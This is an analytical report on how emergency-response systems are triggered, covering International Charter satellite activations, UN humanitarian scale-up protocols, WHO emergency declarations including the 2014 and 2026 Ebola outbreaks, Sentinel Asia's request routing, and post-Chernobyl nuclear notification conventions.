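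Two of the 2024 floods show how the delays add up. Afghanistan's floods began on May 10, UNOSAT triggered the Charter on May 13, and the Charter announced its first map on May 15. In Kenya, the request came more than five weeks after the flood's start date in the database, but the first map appeared the next day. Handling the call took hours and the rest of the process took days, so a faster duty desk would save little time. An earlier request could save several days.

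A map can still be useful after the first few days, but a four-day wait is far more serious for people trapped under buildings. One project manager in 2024 described a team that aimed to produce at least one map a day for the first weeks of an activation, and sent some of them over WhatsApp to three groups of firefighters.

### Growth and signs of strain

The Charter had 51 activations in 2022, 63 in 2023 and 85 in 2024. Activations rose by 35% between 2023 and 2024, while the number of eligible disasters in EM-DAT barely changed, from 556 to 550. People were asking for help with a larger share of disasters. Climate change can therefore hardly explain the jump in 2024, although the speakers in the French talk suggested that it might be behind the recent increase, because around 90% of activations are for hazards sensitive to it. Sixteen of the 22 additional activations in 2024 came from proxies,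 with Sentinel Asia responsible for nine.

Activations then fell to between 66 and 70 in 2025, which was still more than in any year before 2024. This range is based on the Charter's numbering. The last activation of 2024 was number 941. The International Charter's *Flood in Morocco*, from December 16, 2025, is number 1007, and the International Charter's *Flood in South Africa*, from January 16, 2026, is number 1012. The pace seems to have slowed again in 2026. The International Charter's *Earthquake in Venezuela*, about the two large earthquakes of June 24, is number 1036, which implies 25 to 29 activations in roughly the first half of the year. A Charter web page from 2026 gives a total of "over 1,100", but this fits the numbering only if it includes requests that never became activations.

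The number of bodies that can trigger the Charter has kept growing, reaching 107 authorized users in 96 countries by September 2025. Activations still fell after 2024, which is weak evidence that adding users does not by itself lead to a surge in requests.

The 2024 surge in activations was the best test so far of how the Charter copes with heavy demand, and the service held up fairly well. Members supplied an average of 109 new images per activation, compared with 119 in 2023 and 108 in 2022. These figures exclude images from American commercial satellites. The time to the first map was about the same as in 2023.

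The staff showed more sign of strain. Nine members took weekly turns as emergency on-call officer. Argentina's space agency handled 15 calls, Russia's 13 and the European Space Agency only four. The members put the difference down to chance, since nobody can predict which week will be busy. Project managers often missed the 45-day deadline for their reports, and the Charter's secretariat sometimes took up to a month to approve them. UNOSAT reported that its involvement in activations had risen 44% over the previous year. UN agencies also made heavy use of deputy project managers, a post the Charter had created in 2023 partly to help managers who were too busy.

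The supply of images is also concentrated. American commercial satellites provided 16,269 of the 28,359 images in 2024, or 57%, and contributed to 67 of the 85 activations. Image counts somewhat exaggerate their importance, because images from different satellites cover different amounts of ground and mapmakers do not use every image. Even so, the Charter depends heavily on a few companies that have no seat on its Board.

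## How does the UN humanitarian system declare a scale-up?

Unlike activation of the Charter, a humanitarian system-wide scale-up is declared by a central official, the Emergency Relief Coordinator, and has a high threshold. The crisis must exceed the existing capacity to lead, coordinate and deliver aid, and the coordinator must consult the heads of the main aid organizations before deciding.

Those heads are the Principals of the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC). The committee was created in June 1992 as a result of a UN General Assembly resolution on strengthening humanitarian aid, according to the IASC's *Humanitarian System-Wide Scale-Up Activation, Frequently Asked Questions* (2018). The Principals run UN agencies, such as the World Food Programme, and bodies outside the UN, such as the international Red Cross federation. The coordinator chairs the committee and leads OCHA, the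 UN's humanitarian coordination office. Tom Fletcher has held the post since late 2024. The Emergency Directors Group, which sits below the Principals, consists of the officials who run each organization's emergency work.

Scale-ups are rare. Tyler and Gorgeu list 12 between March 2019 and January 2024, counting Türkiye and Syria separately after the 2023 earthquakes. The Charter averages about 12 activations every three months.

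### From first assessment to decision

Protocol 1, the IASC's 2018 rulebook for scale-ups, sets a two-day timetable. Within 24 hours of the event, OCHA compiles an initial assessment for the coordinator. The assessment draws on media reports, national statistics, early results from a rapid survey of needs, and a report from the UN's senior humanitarian official in the country. OCHA also asks the aid organizations' headquarters whether they recommend activating their own emergency procedures.

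The emergency directors meet within 24 hours of receiving the assessment and agree on recommendations. The coordinator then convenes the Principals, no later than 48 hours after the crisis began, and presents the recommendations on a "no objections" basis, meaning they stand unless someone objects. The Principals try to reach a consensus, but the coordinator makes the final decision. A Principal who wants a scale-up can ask for this meeting but cannot start the response.

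The coordinator must tell the affected government, at the highest level, that a scale-up is under consideration, and must explain the decision afterward. The protocol does not require the government's consent, but governments can still have considerable influence, as the delay over Türkiye in February 2023 showed.

If OCHA and the emergency directors each take their full 24 hours, the Principals have to meet and the coordinator has to decide just as the 48 hours run out. The timetable also suits earthquakes much better than wars or droughts, because in a crisis that worsens gradually, the assessment is due once there has been a "dramatic deterioration", and people can disagree for months about whether that has happened.

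### Five criteria without cutoffs

The assessment covers five criteria, which the IASC defines roughly as follows:

- **Scale:** how many people the crisis affects or could affect, including as a share of the population, and how large an area.
- **Urgency:** how many people have fled, how many are dying, whether survivors can get life-saving help, and whether they face serious threats to their safety.
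- **Complexity:** whether the emergency has several layers, many organizations are involved, politics may distort the response, and aid workers face danger or cannot reach people.
- **Capacity:** whether local or international responders lack the numbers, expertise or leadership to cope.
- **Risk of failure to deliver:** whether aid is likely to fall short of the need, in view of problems such as human rights violations, worsening hunger or unrest.

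None of these criteria has a numerical cutoff. The protocol refers to crude mortality rates, for example, but doesn't specify a rate that would justify a scale-up. It also doesn't weight the criteria or set a minimum number that a crisis has to meet. Two coordinators could therefore look at the same figures and reach different decisions without either breaking the rules.

This looseness has some advantages. Death counts are unreliable in the first two days of a disaster, and a fixed number could exclude a small country where most of the population needs help. But Tyler and Gorgeu found that people in the system interpreted the criteria flexibly and mostly explained their support for a scale-up by what they hoped it would achieve. They also found a tension within the criteria, because poor access counts in favor of a scale-up under "complexity" even though extra staff in the capital may do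 little to open a road or persuade a government to issue permits. Some interviewees supported activation in Ethiopia and Haiti partly to put pressure on the authorities. Others thought it would raise expectations that aid organizations could not meet.

The official guidance is also confusing about capacity. The IASC says in its FAQ that a scale-up does not depend on an assessment of national capacity, yet the fourth criterion includes weak local capacity. The IASC probably wanted to spare governments the embarrassment of an official finding that they could not cope.

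### What an activation sets in motion

A scale-up triggers a set of measures, most of them about leadership, planning and money. One is to activate clusters, which are groups of organizations that work in the same field, such as health or shelter, under a lead agency.

| Deadline | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Aid organizations form a joint country team, and the UN's resident coordinator becomes acting humanitarian coordinator |
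| 72 hours after the crisis begins | A humanitarian coordinator takes up the post for up to six months, and the first emergency money goes out |
| First 72 hours | The country's coordinator issues a statement of priorities, and the team completes a situation analysis |
| 72 hours after activation | Clusters start work, with coordinators and information managers |
| Day 5 | The country team launches a flash appeal for money |
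| Two weeks | The team reports on needs across all fields, and the Principals review the leadership arrangements |
| Five months | A peer review examines the response |
| 9 to 12 months | An independent evaluation takes place |

Some of these deadlines run from the start of the crisis, so a late decision makes them impossible to meet. When the coordinator activated the scale-up for Türkiye and Syria on day eight, the 72-hour deadlines for appointing a coordinator and releasing money had already passed.

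A scale-up also doesn't always trigger everything on the list. Tyler and Gorgeu studied activations in Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Haiti and Somalia, and only Afghanistan's included a flash appeal. All four countries received money from the Central Emergency Response Fund, which the coordinator controls, but that fund also pays for responses to emergencies without a scale-up. In Haiti, only five of eight UN bodies activated their own emergency procedures.

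A scale-up lasts up to six months and then expires automatically. In exceptional circumstances, such as if the crisis worsens further, the coordinator can extend it once, for three months. The country team is supposed to set benchmarks at the start and write a plan for returning to normal operations.

### The version for epidemics

The IASC's *Humanitarian System-Wide Scale-Up Activation Protocol for the Control of Infectious Disease Events* (2019) sets separate rules for epidemics. The Emergency Relief Coordinator still makes the final decision, but on the recommendations of the emergency directors and the head of the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO rates the risk from an outbreak as low, moderate, high or very high, and advises whether the IASC should discuss a scale-up. Outside organizations such as Médecins Sans Frontières or national disease-control agencies may join the Principals'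 meeting.

The timetable allows ten days from detection of the outbreak to the decision, including three days for verification and then one for WHO's risk assessment. The five criteria have the same names but cover different matters, including the risk of international spread and of restrictions on travel and trade, and they still have no numerical cutoffs.

After activation, the "no regrets" principle applies to people as well as money. Organizations commit to sending experienced staff immediately and withdrawing them later if they turn out not to be needed. But WHO, the emergency directors and the Principals have already considered the request by then, so this tolerance for false alarms applies after most of the checking is done.

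The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) tested this timetable. According to UNICEF (2026), the first alerts appeared on social media on May 5, and by May 16 the disease had reached at least nine health zones in Ituri province. The outbreak was officially declared on May 15, and WHO declared its own international emergency on May 17 (WHO, *Ongoing outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*). The scale-up followed on June 9 (Fletcher 2026, *'Time Is Not On Our Side,' UN Relief Chief Warns*).

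The activation came 35 days after the first alerts and 25 days after the official declaration. If the declaration counts as verification, the protocol required a decision by about May 22, so the decision was 18 days late. In *UN Relief Chief Calls for Urgent Support to Contain Ebola*, a statement made a month after the activation, Fletcher (2026) gave no reason for the delay but warned that further delay would "be measured in Ebola deaths". By then, more than 1,700 people in the DRC had caught the disease and 600 had died.

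The late scale-up was not to blame for those deaths. WHO and Africa's disease-control agency, Africa CDC, were supporting a response led by the Congolese government, and under the protocol, organizations should not wait for the decision before acting. Mukesh Kapila, a columnist who has long called for independent evaluation of aid, argues in *DRC's Ebola Outbreak* (2026) that the virus got ahead of the response because people were slow to recognize the outbreak. A faster vote among the Principals would not have made up for that delay.

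The scale-up brought extra leadership and money. Fletcher sent a Senior Ebola Coordinator to the affected areas and released up to $60 million for the DRC and neighboring countries. By September, the towns of Bunia and Beni had operational hubs, but the outbreak had spread across six provinces. Under the rules, the initial scale-up can last until December 9, 2026, at the latest, and an extension could run until March 9, 2027. At the end of an epidemic scale-up, unlike an ordinary one, the Principals meet to formally close or extend it.

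### Why the IASC replaced Level 3

The present rules replaced an earlier procedure, the Level 3 emergency, or L3. The IASC created it in 2012 because, after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti and floods in Pakistan, it wanted a way to mobilize the whole system faster. The name came from aid organizations' internal scales for grading emergencies, on which level three is typically the highest. The IASC's *Humanitarian System-Wide Emergency Activation* initially limited the procedure to sudden-onset crises but left open extending it to slower ones.

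The IASC used L3 seven times between 2013 and 2018, once for a typhoon in the Philippines and six times for conflicts. The typhoon activation lasted three months. Iraq's lasted 41 months and Syria's 72, although the IASC had originally envisaged six months for each. According to Tyler and Gorgeu, officials already feared the message that ending an activation would send. People had come to treat the label as a ranking of the world's crises and a way to raise money, and active emergencies accumulated.

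The IASC therefore changed the name, limited extensions and stated that a scale-up does not rank crises. In the 2018 protocol, it also replaced "reputational risk", one of the L3 procedure's five criteria, with the risk of failing to deliver aid. But the 2019 epidemic protocol defines this risk partly by media attention and by what donors and the public expect of the UN, so the criterion still covers reputation.

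The IASC's own guidance was not entirely consistent about money or publicity. Its FAQ rules out using a scale-up for fundraising or media campaigns, but also says that one "may help to raise funds". UNHCR's *IASC Scale Up Activation* (2018) goes further and describes the decision as a "high level priority statement" that should generate attention.

The 2018 reform also offered little to countries whose crises would last for years. The IASC said at the time that it was considering a separate system for them. Officials discussed a protocol for sustaining a larger response after the first surge but, according to Tyler and Gorgeu, never completed it. When a scale-up ended on time, the country therefore returned to ordinary arrangements, whether or not its crisis had eased.

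### Did the new rules work?

The emergency directors asked for a review because the old problems seemed to be returning. For the 2024 learning paper, Tyler and Gorgeu interviewed almost all the directors, along with donors, NGO staff and officials in the four focus countries. They also compared the timing of the scale-ups with that of individual agencies' emergency declarations.

Interviewees broadly agreed that activations increased staffing and encouraged organizations to work together. A cluster leader in Afghanistan described gaining a full-time information team and coordinators in seven regions. The extra energy usually faded after about six months, so extending a scale-up rarely brought in many more people. In Haiti, funding for one coordinator lasted only six weeks. Official limits on staff numbers hindered the scale-ups in Haiti and Somalia. Benchmarks helped in some countries, but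 interviewees said that others copied theirs from elsewhere. No interviewee could recall using a transition plan.

These findings come mostly from people who run the system, such as emergency directors, who have some reason to think well of a tool they use. Their consensus is good evidence of how officials experience scale-ups, but much weaker evidence that scale-ups save lives. Tyler and Gorgeu say their work was not an evaluation and could not establish how effective the activations were, because nobody had adequate data on deployments, money or results. They also could not consult national governments and local organizations thoroughly enough to draw on their views.

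The dates are a more direct test of whether the time limits worked. The table's dates up to 2023 come mainly from Tyler and Gorgeu. Later dates, and the end date for Sudan, come from OCHA's *The Pulse of Humanitarian Coordination 2024* (2025) and from Fletcher.

| Crisis | Activated | Ended | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclones, Mozambique | March 2019 | June 2019 | 3 |
| Ebola, DRC | June 2019 | March 2020 | 10 |
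| Covid-19, worldwide | April 2020 | January 2021 | 9 |
| Conflict, Ethiopia | April 2021 | October 2023 | 30 |
| Taliban takeover, Afghanistan | September 2021 | March 2023 | 19 |
| Conflict, Ukraine | March 2022 | Unclear | At least 12 |
| Drought, Somalia | August 2022 | October 2023 | 14 |
| Earthquakes, Türkiye | February 2023 | May 2023 | 3 |
| Earthquakes, Syria | February 2023 | August 2023 | 6 |
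| Conflict, Haiti | April 2023 | September 2023 | 5 |
| Conflict, DRC | June 2023 | December 2023 | 6.5 |
| Conflict, Sudan | August 2023 | December 2025 | 28 |
| Conflict, Lebanon | October 2024 | April 2025 | 6 |
| Conflict, Syria | December 2024 | June 2025 | 6 |
| Ebola, DRC | June 2026 | | |

Six of the first 14 activations exceeded the nine-month maximum, but the median length still fell from 28 months under L3 to about eight. Part of the fall is because the newer activations include more natural disasters and epidemics, which tend to have clearer endings. But the median for conflicts alone also fell, from about 30 months to between 9 and 13, depending on when Ukraine's activation ended.

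Even the end date of the Ukraine scale-up is uncertain. Tyler and Gorgeu say it ended in March 2023, but they also say it had lasted 22 months by January 2024 and that its expiry was still under discussion. OCHA's list of scale-ups in 2024 omits Ukraine. One emergency director told Tyler and Gorgeu that donors had opposed ending the scale-up and that the coordinator would not have ended it against their wishes.

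War broke out in Ethiopia's northern region of Tigray in November 2020, but the UN did not activate a scale-up until about five months later, in April 2021. Some agencies had been working closely with the government, and one emergency director recalled that parts of the country team "were not ready to accept what was happening". The UN sent a deputy humanitarian coordinator before the scale-up. Supporters of the activation hoped it would push the team to treat the situation as an emergency and engage with all sides.

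Many more staff arrived in the first two months, but visa problems slowed deployments, and agencies struggled to send people beyond the capital. The country team barely followed its benchmarks after two months. Under the protocol, the scale-up should have ended by January 2022 even with an extension. Instead, the IASC expanded it in April 2022 to drought-affected areas and to others where people needed protection or aid workers lacked access. It ended on October 2, 2023, about 21 months past the maximum. A senior OCHA official said that ending it earlier would have signaled to the Ethiopian government that all was well while aid workers still lacked access.

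By then, the decision to continue the activation had little to do with its original purpose of bringing in staff quickly. Officials were using it as a political message, so it had no natural end date.

### Funding cuts and reform in 2025 and 2026

Scale-ups for Lebanon, Syria and Sudan were in force at the start of 2025. Lebanon's ended in April, Syria's in June and Sudan's in December. OCHA's list covers the activations in force during 2024, so it would omit any that began later. The 2026 Ebola activation shows that the mechanism remains in use.

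The resources behind the system have shrunk sharply. The United States suspended humanitarian aid in late January 2025, and the IASC's *Summary Record and Action Points* (2025) records that by June Fletcher was telling the Principals about "crippling funding cuts" and widespread layoffs. ALNAP (2025), a research network for the aid sector, reported that funding had fallen to levels not seen for a decade, while the number of people forced from their homes or short of food had more than doubled since 2016. Aid organizations reached nearly 98 million people in 2025, but OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview* set a target of 87 million for 2026.

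Fletcher responded with a reform program called the Humanitarian Reset, which aims to cut bureaucracy and give more power to humanitarian leaders in each country. ICVA, a global network of NGOs, notes that some of the thinking predated the cuts. In late 2024 Fletcher had asked Jan Egeland, head of the Norwegian Refugee Council, and Joyce Msuya of OCHA for a report on simplifying the system. The report included proposals for making humanitarian decisions more quickly and decisively.

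None of this appears to have changed who can declare a scale-up, and the IASC's *Emergency Response* web page gives the same time limits as the 2018 protocol. Gorgeu, who co-wrote the learning paper, used the protocols as his example in *An analytical framework for humanitarian protocol and policy review exercises* (2025), so the review of them continued in some form. The cuts seem to have affected what a scale-up can deliver much more than how one starts. For the Ebola response, Fletcher cited the Reset when he promised a single coordinated operation under the UN's humanitarian coordinator in the DRC.

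The same committees have also used their authority to shrink operations. Soon after the American freeze, the emergency directors recommended an "accelerated transition" of the humanitarian system in eight countries, including Cameroon, Colombia and Eritrea, and the Principals agreed, according to the Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC). Because the committees oversee the whole system rather than only starting responses, they can at least try to decide where a smaller budget will do the most good.

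### The case for a single decision-maker

The main argument for keeping the decision central is that staff and money are scarce. An experienced emergency coordinator sent to Sudan is unavailable for Haiti, whereas the Charter's satellites pass over a flood whether or not anyone has asked for pictures. Staff who coordinate the clusters worldwide told Tyler and Gorgeu that there were about 150 local coordination posts to fill in countries with scale-ups. One said that the system was running very close to its limits. Money is also limited, because donors do not increase the total budget each time the IASC activates a scale-up.

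If any aid organization could trigger a scale-up, each would be tempted to trigger one for the crises it worked in. It would gain attention and perhaps funds, while much of the burden would fall on other organizations and countries. A coordinator who sees every crisis can in principle compare them. A collective decision can also settle arguments within a country team. One team member in Haiti said that the consensus around the scale-up had "brought the country team into the same mental place".

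Coordinators have not rationed scale-ups very strictly. In 2023 there were five at once, the most ever, and several had run past their time limits. Tyler and Gorgeu advise against considering existing scale-ups when deciding on a new one, because they think need should come first. Their advice is humane, but it weakens the argument from scarcity, because a central decision-maker who ignores how many scale-ups are already running can't prevent the system from overcommitting.

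Centralization has also not guaranteed shared priorities once a response is under way. In September 2026, the Congolese health minister said that Ebola cases had peaked in early August. The UN's coordinator thought it was too soon to say so, and scientists at Africa CDC reported that the trend varied by location. Kapila adds that after four months nobody could say how many agencies were responding or how much money had arrived, despite "coordinators galore". His column is an opinion piece about an unusually difficult outbreak, and some disagreement over fresh data is normal. Still, the column suggests that an official with the authority to start a response has only limited control over it.

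The more obvious drawback is delay. Scale-up came eight days after the 2023 earthquakes, five weeks after the first alerts of Ebola in 2026, and about five months after the Tigray crisis began. Some of that time was spent recognizing the problem and some on diplomacy, and a rule that let others trigger the response might not have avoided either. In the cases that Tyler and Gorgeu examined, UN agencies had often activated their own procedures before the scale-up. This makes a late decision less harmful, but it also means that some of the value usually credited to the scale-up comes from agencies that acted without it.

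Politics and inconsistency are harder to excuse because the protocol's flexible criteria leave so much room for both. Donors could help keep Ukraine's scale-up in place, and a supporter of Haiti's scale-up justified it by saying that the country had been "off the radar for a long time". Numerical cutoffs would make such decisions more predictable, but the figures they require are often missing in the worst crises.

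Tyler and Gorgeu suggest separating the functions that a scale-up now combines. A watch list, for example, could include countries where conditions are worsening and countries whose scale-up has just ended. The coordinator could then keep attention on a crisis without mobilizing the whole system, and could end a mobilization without appearing to abandon the people it was meant to help.

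## How do other networks separate warning from declaration?

An emergency system can let many people give warnings but leave one official to decide whether there is an emergency. Under the International Health Regulations, for example, which are binding rules on diseases that could cross borders, nearly 200 states must report worrying events to WHO, but only its Director-General can declare an international emergency. In Sentinel Asia, the regional satellite network, a single office forwards the more demanding requests to the Charter, but nobody declares emergencies. Under the two conventions on nuclear accidents, states must warn others about their own accidents, and no international official declares an emergency.

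### Four questions for health officials

When doctors or laboratories report something odd, national officials assess it with a flowchart in Annex 2 of the regulations. According to the *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza is always notifiable. For other diseases, including Ebola, and for any other event that might be of international concern, officials have to answer four questions:

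1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. The annex breaks each question into smaller ones, some of them very easy to satisfy. For example, officials should answer yes to the fourth question if foreign officials or international media have asked for more information about the event. A state could therefore have to notify WHO of a cluster of deaths before anyone knows the cause, if the cluster is unusual for the district and foreign journalists have asked about it.

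The amended Article 6 requires states to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event (English text in *Statuut van de Wereldgezondheidsorganisatie*, from the Dutch government's official publisher, Officiële Bekendmakingen). The article sets no time limit for the assessment, although a WHO (2023) compilation of proposed amendments shows that Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand all wanted a limit of 48 hours. A government can therefore delay notification by taking longer over its assessment, without missing the deadline.

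Each state notifies WHO through one office, its national focal point, so fewer people can officially report an outbreak than might notice one. The focal point may also need approval from elsewhere in government. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the British focal point seeks sign-off from the health ministry before it notifies WHO of a confirmed case of a disease that states must always report. It may discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO before laboratory confirmation, which partly makes up for the sign-off requirement.

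The regulations also provide ways around a slow or reluctant government. States must tell WHO about risks they find outside their own territory if they see evidence such as an infected traveler. WHO can also follow up reports from doctors, journalists or anyone else. It must ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to send an initial reply and whatever information it has. If the state then declines WHO's offer to work together and the danger is great enough, WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

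Under Article 11, WHO generally does not share a state's notification with other states until WHO declares an emergency, confirms international spread, or finds that control measures are likely to fail or that the notifying state cannot carry them out. A health ministry can therefore warn WHO without immediately exposing its country to travel bans, but neighboring countries may learn of the danger later than they would like.

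### From notification to declaration

An international health emergency, officially called a public health emergency of international concern, is an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other states through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Like the criteria for a scale-up, this definition has no numerical cutoffs.

The Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency after considering information from the affected state, the Annex 2 flowchart, scientific evidence, an assessment of the risks, and the advice of an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The committee's advice is not binding. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although most of the committee's members had opposed it.

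The affected state cannot veto a declaration, but its response can affect how quickly one is made. The Director-General must first consult the state. If the two agree that there is an emergency, the committee only has to advise on what countries should do. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General must consult the committee before deciding.

A declaration brings assistance and guidance but formally compels nobody, because the amended regulations define the temporary recommendations WHO then issues as "non-binding advice". But other governments may respond by restricting travel and trade on their own authority, so an affected country has good reason to fear a declaration and WHO has a reason to hesitate.

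### Early notice and late declaration in 2014

The first known patient in the West African Ebola epidemic fell ill in southeastern Guinea in December 2013. Guinea's health ministry issued an alert about an unidentified illness in mid-March 2014, and a laboratory in France identified Ebola about a week later. On March 23, WHO publicly reported the outbreak, with 49 cases and 29 deaths.

By the end of March the disease had reached Liberia, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the outbreak unprecedented. Sierra Leone confirmed cases in late May. In late June the charity said the epidemic was out of control. A traveler took the virus to Nigeria in July. WHO convened an Emergency Committee on August 6 and 7, and Margaret Chan, then the Director-General, declared an emergency on August 8. By then, countries had reported more than 1,700 cases and over 900 deaths.

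The declaration came 138 days after WHO's public notice. WHO had known about the outbreak throughout, so a lower threshold for notification would not have helped. Emails published by the Associated Press in 2015 showed WHO officials had discussed in June whether to declare an emergency. They worried that it would anger the affected countries, harm their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. In 2015, an independent panel that reviewed WHO's performance called the delay unjustifiable.

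Their worries had some basis, since the same panel found that nearly a quarter of WHO's member states had imposed travel bans or other measures beyond those WHO recommended. The panel proposed an intermediate level of alert so that WHO could call for help earlier without issuing its highest alert.

The declaration was even slower in the DRC's Ebola outbreak of 2018 to 2020. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) compared six outbreaks and found that this one had the longest wait between detection and an international declaration. The country announced the outbreak on August 1, 2018. The Emergency Committee advised against declaring an emergency at three meetings before changing its advice in July 2019.

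Neither case shows how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved. Much of the large-scale foreign help for West Africa lagged behind the declaration, arriving in September 2014 or later, and aid workers and some governments had already been responding for months. But when everyone waits for one official to declare an emergency, that official's diplomatic worries can delay the response, however good the reporting rules are.

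### The 2024 amendments

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted a package of amendments by consensus on June 1, 2024. They entered into force for most countries on September 19, 2025. Eleven states, including the United States, Argentina, Israel and Italy, rejected them, and seven of those states said they needed parliamentary approval first. The amendments took effect a year later for Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, which had rejected an earlier change to the timetable for amendments.

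The main change to the alert system was a new highest level. The Director-General can now classify an international emergency as a "pandemic emergency" if the disease is spreading widely in several states, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The emergency must also require rapid international action across whole governments and societies.

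States added a level of alarm above the international emergency but rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events that fell short of one, even though the delay in 2014 had occurred at that lower level. Some governments may have feared that an early alert would bring the same travel bans as a full declaration, but sooner.

Local and international teams respond to most outbreaks without an emergency declaration. They did so when an Ebola outbreak began in the DRC's Kasai province in September 2025. There were 64 cases and 45 deaths by the time it ended on December 1, according to an outbreak notice from WHO (2026). WHO declared no new international emergency in 2025, and in September it ended the one it had declared for mpox in 2024.

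### An early declaration in 2026

The next Ebola outbreak in the DRC went very differently. WHO received an alert on May 5, 2026, about an unknown illness in Ituri province that had killed four health workers within four days. A team investigated on May 13, and laboratory tests confirmed Ebola on May 15. Tedros declared an international emergency on May 17, before the Emergency Committee had met, which he said no Director-General had done before (WHO, 2026). The committee met on May 19 and agreed that the outbreak was an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency.

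Tedros had consulted the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda, where two travelers from the DRC had tested positive. In *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), WHO thanks both governments for their frankness and describes a decision made on incomplete evidence. The DRC had only eight confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones. But eight of 13 samples had tested positive and deaths were clustering in several areas, so WHO inferred that the outbreak was probably much larger than reported. There was also no approved vaccine for this species of the virus.

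| | 2014 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First known or suspected case | December 2013 | April 24 |
| Public announcement | March 23 | May 15 |
| Emergency Committee first met | August 6 | May 19 |
| International emergency declared | August 8 | May 17 |
| Days from announcement to declaration | 138 | 2 |
| Reported deaths around the time of declaration | More than 900 | About 80 |

This time, the main delay came before the announcement. Early samples in Ituri tested negative because local laboratories used a standard Ebola test that did not detect this species, and staff had to send samples to the capital. WHO's outbreak notice refers to a "critical four-week detection gap". The gap was probably longer. Reuters' *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months* (2026) reports that WHO officials later estimated the outbreak had begun about two months before its discovery. By Think Global Health's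 count, when officials announced the outbreak, it was five times as large as the West African one had been at the same stage.

Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), who work on BEACON, an open-access disease surveillance program at Boston University, describe signals the program reported from the region in the weeks before the outbreak was official. These may have been unofficial hints of the outbreak, but such signals are much easier to interpret afterward, when we know which one mattered. Some critics also fault WHO for waiting until May 15 to make public what it had heard on May 5.

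The quick declaration did not stop the epidemic. By November 17, the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the next day Tedros kept the emergency in force. By the end of the month, the death toll had passed 6,000, according to Euronews' *Ebola outbreak kills more than 6,000 in DR Congo* (2026). Xinhua's *WHO warns Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains concerning* (2026) reports that the epidemic is now the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record, after the West African one, which killed more than 11,300 people.

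The early declaration may still have kept the outbreak from becoming even worse. Armed groups were fighting in the area, and by mid-November WHO had verified 81 attacks on health care. A declaration attracts attention, but somebody still has to supply the money, staff and security. Donors pledged money quickly in May, though Africa CDC said the pledges shrank from $500 million to $290 million within a week. WHO's own contingency fund had provided only $3.9 million by May 20.

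Africa CDC, like WHO's Director-General, can now declare an emergency. Its version is called a public health emergency of continental security, and it declared one for this outbreak as well. In August 2024 it declared one for mpox a day before WHO declared its own. This gives a region another way to call for help if WHO hesitates, although the two bodies could send conflicting messages. The separate scale-up rules for infectious diseases add a third decision, which in 2026 came more than three weeks after WHO's declaration.

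### How Sentinel Asia passes requests to the Charter

Sentinel Asia is a voluntary network of space agencies and disaster agencies in Asia and the Pacific. It began as a pilot project in 2006 and covers only natural disasters. *Analysis of the activations of the selected satellite-based emergency mapping mechanisms* (Kvasha, 2022) reports 112 member organizations, of which 95 are from 29 countries and regions and 17 are international. Some supply satellite data and others analyze it.

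A member that needs images sends a request to the Asian Disaster Reduction Centre in Kobe, Japan. The center alerts the space agencies in the network, which decide what they can photograph, and analysts turn the images into maps. Nobody has to declare an emergency, and the disaster doesn't have to be large enough to draw international attention.

The center also controls escalation, because only it can submit Sentinel Asia's requests to the International Charter Space and Major Disasters. It does so on behalf of a national user, who presumably wants more images than the region's satellites can provide. The Charter's 2024 totals show 88 activations and 16 escalations, but not whether the center turned down requests to escalate in the other 72 cases or the users already had enough images.

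Some countries use this route even though they could go to the Charter directly. Myanmar has had direct access since 2017, yet its request after Typhoon Yagi in September 2024 came through Sentinel Asia. So did the request for Japan's January 2024 earthquake, although Japan's space agency is a Charter member. By Kvasha's count, India's space agency made 35 requests to the Charter and 15 to Sentinel Asia up to 2020.

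There are several likely reasons. A call to the regional network can start a local response and leave open a global one, so the user doesn't have to decide at the outset whether a flood is a "major disaster". Staff may already know the people at the center, and analysts in neighboring countries may know the terrain. A few images from a regional satellite may be enough for a landslide in one valley.

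Direct access is still useful as a backup. If the center were slow or refused to escalate, a disaster agency with its own Charter access could telephone the Charter itself. The center's mistakes therefore matter less than they would if it were the only route to the Charter. They matter more for agencies without their own access, though the UN can sometimes make the request for them.

Kvasha asks whether countries already covered by Sentinel Asia should aim to join the Charter, since a larger network has more trouble communicating. She also worries that every mapping service might concentrate on the same large disaster and overlook smaller ones. A regional center that handles most requests itself could reduce that danger. She suggested that both systems were close to their maximum number of activations, but this now looks too pessimistic. Sentinel Asia's total for 2024 was more than three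 times its 2007 to 2020 average of about 24 activations a year.

### When a state stays silent about a nuclear accident

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on April 26, 1986, and Soviet authorities did not warn neighboring countries. On the morning of April 28, staff at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometers away, detected radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening.

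Five months later, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear cooperation and safety, adopted two conventions. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident took effect in October 1986, and the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency followed in February 1987.

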